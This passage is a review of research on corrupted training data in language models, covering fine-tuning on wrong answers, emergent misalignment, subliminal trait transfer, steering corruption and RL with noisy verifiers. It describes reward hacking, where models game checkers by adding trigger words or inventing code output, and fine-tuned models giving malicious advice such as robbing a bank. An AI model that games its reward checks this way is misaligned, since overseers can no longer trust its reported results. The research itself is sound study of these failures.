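The counts of answers graded excellent, the top grade, give the warning some support. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave 89 excellent answers to the finance questions and 78 to the legal ones. After fine-tuning on data with 10% obviously wrong answers, it gave 16 and 9. But the counts hardly changed with more errors, and were 17 and 6 at 50% wrong answers. If the wrong answers had caused the drop, five times as many should have made it worse. A likelier cause is fine-tuning itself, perhaps because the correct training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's usual ones. A model fine-tuned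 only on correct answers would have settled the matter, but the researchers did not train one, and the 0% point on their charts is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning.

They also claim a clear threshold at 50% correct data, which the voting argument for labels gives some reason to expect. They tested the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. If fine-tuning on a mixture teaches a model one right and one wrong way of answering, this setting should favour the way that is more common in the training data. GPT-4o starts with a strong tendency to answer correctly, which could explain why the failures begin only at some point below 50% correct data, especially when the errors are subtle.

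The data are too coarse to confirm this. For subtle errors, most of the damage appears between 75% and 90% wrong data, with no measurements in between. The coding results fit a power law about as well as a threshold. The model gave 10% bad answers when 50% of the data was wrong and 49% when 90% was wrong. A power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 2.7 and predicts 30% bad answers at 75% wrong data, where the measured value was 29%. The researchers ran every combination three times, but their tables give only one score for each, so small differences between scores mean little. They also used a single model and a single dataset size, so it is unclear whether the curve would steepen with more data.

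### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

Wrong answers about one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

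Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their fine-tuned models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The finance and legal models gave none when half or less of their training data was wrong. At 75% wrong data, between 0% and 9.5% of their answers were malicious, depending on the subject and the type of error. At 90%, the range was 22.5% to 46.5%. The coding models gave no malicious answers at any level. The table for health repeats the finance figures exactly, which looks like a mistake, so it adds no evidence.

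Misbehaviour spread to other subjects only at levels of corruption where the models already did badly in the subject they were trained on. When 75% of the legal answers in the training data were obviously wrong, 41% of the model's legal advice was poor or dangerous, but only 2.3% of its answers to unrelated questions were malicious.

Wang and colleagues also found that the amount of misalignment depends on the share of wrong answers in the training data, and their results suggest that the underlying change begins well before misalignment is visible. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in all their misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. In models trained on mixtures of right and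 wrong answers, its activity rose with as little as 5% wrong data, and it sometimes predicted misalignment before the models' answers showed any.

Malicious answers may therefore seem to appear suddenly partly because of how they are scored. The grader used by Wang and colleagues counts an answer as misaligned only if its rating passes a cut-off. As with exact-match scores, an internal tendency can grow steadily for a long time before any answer passes. The feature's activity, which is a continuous measure, appears to rise before half the data are wrong.

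The order of the data also matters. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and found that fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment completely. The insecure code dataset has 6,000 examples, so about 97% of the combined data was still insecure code. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed 600 correct answers with 5,400 wrong ones, the model still became misaligned. The two experiments used different subjects and graders, but the contrast suggests that the corrupted fraction predicts little about the result of fine-tuning unless good and bad examples are well mixed.

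### A claimed phase transition at 250 examples

Training data can pass on a trait without containing any visible error. Cloud and co-workers showed in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on meaningless data, such as lists of numbers, may acquire a trait of the model that generated the data. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) asked how much of this data is needed to pass on a trait. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to be sycophantic by agreeing with users' false statements, and then had it generate sequences of random-looking numbers. They fine-tuned copies of a second, well-behaved GPT-2 on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 of these sequences.

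With 250 sequences, the rate of sycophantic answers reached about 94%, an increase of more than 50 percentage points. With more sequences, the rate stayed roughly level, within about 10 points. Vir and Bhatnagar describe this as a sharp phase transition.

Their evidence is weak. Only one tested amount lies below the jump, so a steady rise from 100 to 250 sequences would have produced the same chart. They define the breaking point as the smallest amount at which sycophancy exceeds that of the original GPT-2 by 5%, a threshold that any rising curve would cross somewhere. They report no repeated runs and tested only one model size. The matching figure of 250 in the pre-training study means little, because both teams tested 100 and 250 but no amounts in between.

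The horizontal axis shows the number of sequences used in this last round of fine-tuning, all of which came from the sycophantic model, so the corrupted fraction was 100% every time. A rapid change followed by a plateau is common as a model learns something new, and it doesn't show how many bad examples a mostly clean dataset can contain before the model degrades.

The scoring may also be unreliable. A small program judged each answer by its similarity to reference answers. GPT-2 is a weak model, and after fine-tuning on lists of numbers it may produce answers that neither agree nor disagree, which the program could misjudge. On public tests of truthfulness, safety and reasoning, scores also fell for most of the control models, which had learned from numbers generated by the original GPT-2. Reasoning scores fell by about 25% in both groups. Much of the general decline therefore came from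 the fine-tuning on numbers itself. The extra decline in the poisoned models, compared with the controls, grew gradually as the researchers added sequences, without a jump like the one in sycophancy.

### Corrupted examples for steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Developers collect pairs of responses, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and record the model's internal activations for each. They average the activations for each group and subtract the average without the behaviour from the average with it. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations as it runs strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

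Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted up to 40% of the pairs. They tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on six behaviours, such as seeking power or resisting correction, and repeated each test three times. They conclude that steering is mostly robust up to 10% or 20% corruption but can get much worse beyond that.

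Steering uses a vector computed by averaging activations, and outliers can easily distort an average. When the researchers placed outliers directly among the activations, they could turn the vector by any angle. An attacker who can only supply text has less freedom, because the model has to produce the activations. This probably explains why steering tolerates more corruption than the breakdown point of the mean would suggest.

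The effect of each kind of corruption follows from simple arithmetic. Let d be the correct steering vector. If a fraction ε of the pairs contains random text, the two halves of each bad pair have the same average, and the vector shrinks to (1−ε)d. If the two responses in a fraction ε of the pairs are swapped, it shrinks to (1−2ε)d. If the bad pairs come from another behaviour with vector d′, the result is

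(1−ε)d + εd′,

which can point in a different direction. The table applies these formulas, with the length measured along d. The last two columns assume that d′ is as long as d and points roughly the opposite way, with a cosine similarity of −0.67, which is the value for one of the pairs of behaviours in the study.

| Corrupted fraction | Length left, random text | Length left, swapped pairs | Length left, opposing behaviour | Angle from d, opposing behaviour |
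|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 83% | 5° |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | 67% | 13° |
| 30% | 70% | 40% | 50% | 24° |
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 33% | 42° |

These numbers match the pattern Anderson and colleagues measured. Random text and swapped pairs mainly shortened the vector, with swapped pairs shortening it much more. Only pairs from another behaviour changed its direction substantially. Since shortening does not alter the direction, a developer can undo most of the harm from swapped pairs by adjusting the steering strength afterwards.

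Nothing in the formulas changes abruptly at 10% or 20% corruption. The vector's length falls linearly, and the angle grows smoothly at an increasing rate. A larger experiment supports this reading. With about 8,000 training pairs instead of 800, the results varied less between runs, but the effect of corruption stayed about the same. A threshold should have become sharper with ten times as much data. The main score, the difference between the model's preferences for two possible answers, is also continuous, so it should not create a false jump.

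Bad pairs from a related behaviour often left the intended behaviour almost intact, or even strengthened it, while also pushing the model towards the related behaviour. This side effect may be the greatest danger, because a developer who tested only the intended behaviour would not notice it.

Lee and Valiant's robust estimate, which gives less weight to outlying points, removed most of the harm in many cases when it replaced the ordinary averages. With random text, the results were indistinguishable from those on clean data up to 30% corruption. The method was less reliable when the bad pairs came from a related behaviour, because it sometimes treated the good examples as the outliers. Most other robust estimators hardly helped. The researchers suspect that the activations don't follow the bell-shaped distribution those methods assume, and that having fewer examples than dimensions further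 weakens the estimates.

### Which claims pass the tests for a threshold

The table compares the four experiments that varied the amount of bad data and might show a threshold.

| Experiment | Amounts of bad data | Runs per setting | Sizes compared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* (pre-training) | 100, 250 and 500 documents | 3 | Four models, several dataset sizes | Continuous, with a pass mark |
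| Ouyang and colleagues | 10% to 90%, five levels | 3 | One model, one dataset size | Five grades |
| Vir and Bhatnagar | 100 to 8,000 sequences, seven levels | No repeats reported | One model | Similarity to reference answers |
| Anderson and colleagues | Up to 40% of pairs | 3 | Three models, two dataset sizes | Continuous |

The evidence does not establish either the threshold reported by Ouyang and colleagues or the phase transition reported by Vir and Bhatnagar. Both curves have a steep part, but neither team measured enough points to locate it or tested larger problems to see whether it becomes steeper. The pre-training study has the best evidence for a critical amount, between 100 and 250 documents for one kind of backdoor, but this amount is a number of documents, not a fraction of the training data.

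Researchers could better test the fine-tuning result by training on mixtures with 50% to 90% wrong answers, in steps of 5 points, and repeating this with 600, 6,000 and 60,000 examples. If the voting argument is right and the model follows the more common way of answering, the drop should become steeper and move closer to 50% as the data outweigh what the model learned before.

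## Reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, whereas a model fine-tuned on wrong answers imitates text that someone else wrote. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs tests on the code. The reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Most open models that reason step by step got part of their skill from this method.

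Checkers make two kinds of error. A false negative is a right answer that the checker rejects, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, such as a faulty program that passes incomplete tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that programs comparing answers mostly make false negatives, while language models acting as judges mostly make false positives.

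Let a be the share of right answers that a checker accepts and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The difference

J = a − b

is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. It is negative if the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

### Why the sign of J matters

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold at J = 0 for GRPO, a common training method. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

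Suppose the model answers a problem wrongly with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Let J = a − b. The checker then accepts a share q = a − Jp of all answers, and the rewards have standard deviation σ(p) = √(q(1−q)). The average advantage is (a−q)/σ(p) for right answers and (b−q)/σ(p) for wrong ones, a gap of J/σ(p).

The model controls p through a parameter z, with p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Each answer changes z in proportion to its advantage times the derivative of its log-probability, which is 1−p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. Averaged over both kinds of answer, the change in z is proportional to −p(1−p)J/σ(p). A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so

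dp/dt = −η × (J/σ(p)) × p²(1−p)²,

where η is the learning rate. For p between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive. Wrong answers therefore die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, p only drifts at random. A problem that the model never solves stays unsolved even with a perfect checker, because there is no right answer to reward.

If a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, a checker that accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones accepts 35 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The difference between the two acceptance rates, J, is 0.3, and the share of wrong answers, p, falls at a rate of 0.038η, about 30% of the rate with a perfect checker. For the same model, a checker that accepts 40% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones accepts 20 right answers and about 28 wrong ones. J is then −0.15, and training makes the model worse because p rises at a rate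 of 0.019η.

The corrupted fraction ε, here the share of rewards that are wrong, does not by itself determine the sign of J. A checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. If the model is right 90% of the time, only 27% of the rewards are wrong, but training pushes the model towards wrong answers. When both kinds of error are equally common, J is 1 − 2ε and the threshold is at 50% wrong rewards, as in a vote between two classes.

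### Why noise changes the speed but not the destination

For any positive J, wrong answers decline until none are left. Errors in the rewards slow the decline but don't change its end point, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

That estimate is too optimistic late in training. Solving the equation for the checker with J = 0.3 shows that training takes about 4 times as long as with a perfect checker to reduce wrong answers from 50% to 10%, but 8.5 times as long to reduce them from 50% to 1%. The error eventually shrinks like 1/t² with a perfect checker, where t is the training time, but only like 1/t if there are any false negatives, because rejected right answers keep adding noise even when the model rarely makes mistakes.

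The threshold is sharp only if training continues without limit. The table gives the equation's solution for a model that starts at 50% accuracy, with both kinds of error equally common and time measured in units of 1/η.

| Wrong rewards | Accuracy at time 10 | Accuracy at time 100 | Accuracy at time 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 40% | 72% | 97% | over 99% |
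| 49% | 52% | 72% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 48% | 28% | 3% |
| 60% | 28% | 3% | under 1% |

Longer training steepens the drop around 50%, much as a larger neighbourhood does for a nearest-neighbour vote.

The jump disappears when training includes a KL penalty, a common addition that pulls the model back towards its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles where the penalty balances the rewards. This point moves smoothly with J, so noisier rewards lower the final accuracy as well as slowing learning. The jump returns only as the penalty shrinks to zero.

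### Tests with artificial errors

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using 10,239 Python programming problems and no KL penalty. They flipped test results at random and trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
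|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory in every row. But for J of zero or more, accuracy rises almost in a straight line, as expected when training stops early. The noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one by the end, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether those runs eventually would. Their experiment therefore does not confirm the prediction that noisy and clean runs eventually reach the same accuracy.

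The collapse at J = −0.1 is also much faster than the equation implies, since such a weak signal should change the model slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes overlong answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

The two checkers with J = 0.3 gave different results. The standard deviation σ(p) explains their order better than the 1/t and 1/t² laws, to which Rad and colleagues relate the difference. Under those laws, the checker without false negatives should do better, but it did worse. About 87% of answers are wrong at the start, so a checker that never accepts wrong answers gives few rewards, and σ(p) is small. According to the equation, this makes learning start about 2.3 times as fast as with the other checker.

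### Real checkers

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained four models on mathematics with two real checkers. One was a program that compares final answers, and the other was a small language model acting as a judge. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Comparison program | Judge | Program with correction |
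|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

Llama got worse when the judge supplied the rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found that a language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on one of the benchmarks. That gives a J of about 0.5, at which Llama should still have improved, but more slowly. The judge may have made more errors on Llama's answers than on the answers Cai and colleagues used.

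The correction in the last column uses an estimate of the false negative rate, made by having the small language model recheck some rejected answers. If the rate is 20%, an accepted answer gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. For right answers these weights average to zero, so on average training only lowers the probability of wrong answers. The correction also leaves out GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, so the gain may not come entirely from knowing the false negative rate.

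Another of their experiments contradicts the sign rule more directly. The artificial checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. J was therefore positive (0.75 or 0.35), but the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. Accuracy rose to 31.9% with the correction.

### Errors that change or occur together

A checker's error rates can change as the model improves, because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If the checker accepted 80% of right answers in both cases, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03. The measurement did not follow a single model through training, so it shows only that J could turn negative as a model improves.

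Reward errors can also affect a whole group of answers at once. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that flipping 10% of rewards did less harm when the flips covered whole groups than when they affected answers separately. On programming problems, Qwen3 8B scored 0.883 with whole-group flips, 0.863 with separate flips and 0.884 with clean training. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses every advantage in it, so over many groups the correct signal keeps 1−2ε of its strength, where ε is the flip rate. Separate flips can scramble the order of answers within a group. With whole-group flips, the average loss was about 2 points at 30% noise and much larger from 40%. The validation set has only 90 problems, so the small differences are uncertain.

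The threshold also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and co-workers flipped all rewards for a fraction of the questions. With rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76% for clean training. It learned nothing when the fraction was 50%. These results fit the theory well, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

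The curve is different when the wrong reference answers are mistakes the model itself tends to make. In a study by Zhu and Kang, the loss grew from 1.5 points at 10% wrong references to 9.8 points at 100%, with no collapse at 50%. However, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct.

### When the model learns to exploit the checker

The equation treats all wrong answers alike. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a checker accepts certain wrong answers but not others. They trained two models on long sums of decimal numbers. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final accuracy. A checker that rejected right answers in one format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

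Another checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. A model can earn the full reward by putting "Certainly" in front of sound arithmetic, and the reward then gives no signal for further improvement. To include "python", the model switched to writing code and making up the code's output.

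This collapse happened even though J could not be negative. The checker accepted every right answer, so J was 1−b, which is at least zero. But a model can learn a style of answering without being able to ensure that its answers are right. If its ordinary reasoning is right 60% of the time, that style is rewarded in 60% of cases, while the "python" style is always rewarded, so training favours "python". If the trigger worked only half the time, ordinary reasoning would be rewarded more often, and Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit such a trigger.

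The initial error rate does little to predict failure, because a trigger can be rare at first. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted answers close to the right one. Within about 50 steps it accepted nearly every wrong answer, which brought J close to zero, and learning stalled. The sign rule describes this stall after it happens, but the value of J before training does not predict it.

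Real judges can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. When Plesner and colleagues used a judge with 4 billion parameters, its rewards kept rising while the model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then declined. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the score reached 0.871. They ran each judge only once and did not identify a particular trick the model had learned.

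### Why random rewards can raise scores

If rewards are random, J is zero and accuracy should not improve. But in 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test.

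Shao and co-workers attributed the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. The limit applies to the ratio of new to old probability, so a 20% cap on increases restrains rare tokens but not a token already at 90%, which would reach 100% before it hit the cap. Random updates could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes writing its reasoning as code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family gain too. It instead links the gains to the model becoming more confident in its answers.

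*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from wrong rewards to the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Qwen had probably seen many of them before. On a new benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

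Memorised test problems may not be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The two versions gave sharply different results, although neither contained a real problem. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out skills the model already has, and some random updates make those skills easier to use.

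These results show that the equation ignores something: training can change properties of an answer other than whether it is correct. They don't show that random rewards work in general. At J = 0, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on Rad and colleagues' programming problems. But the results make some evidence of noise tolerance hard to interpret, because a Qwen2.5-Math model that improves on MATH-500 under noisy rewards might have improved without any correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that such experiments include a run with random rewards and test on problems published after the model's training data were collected.
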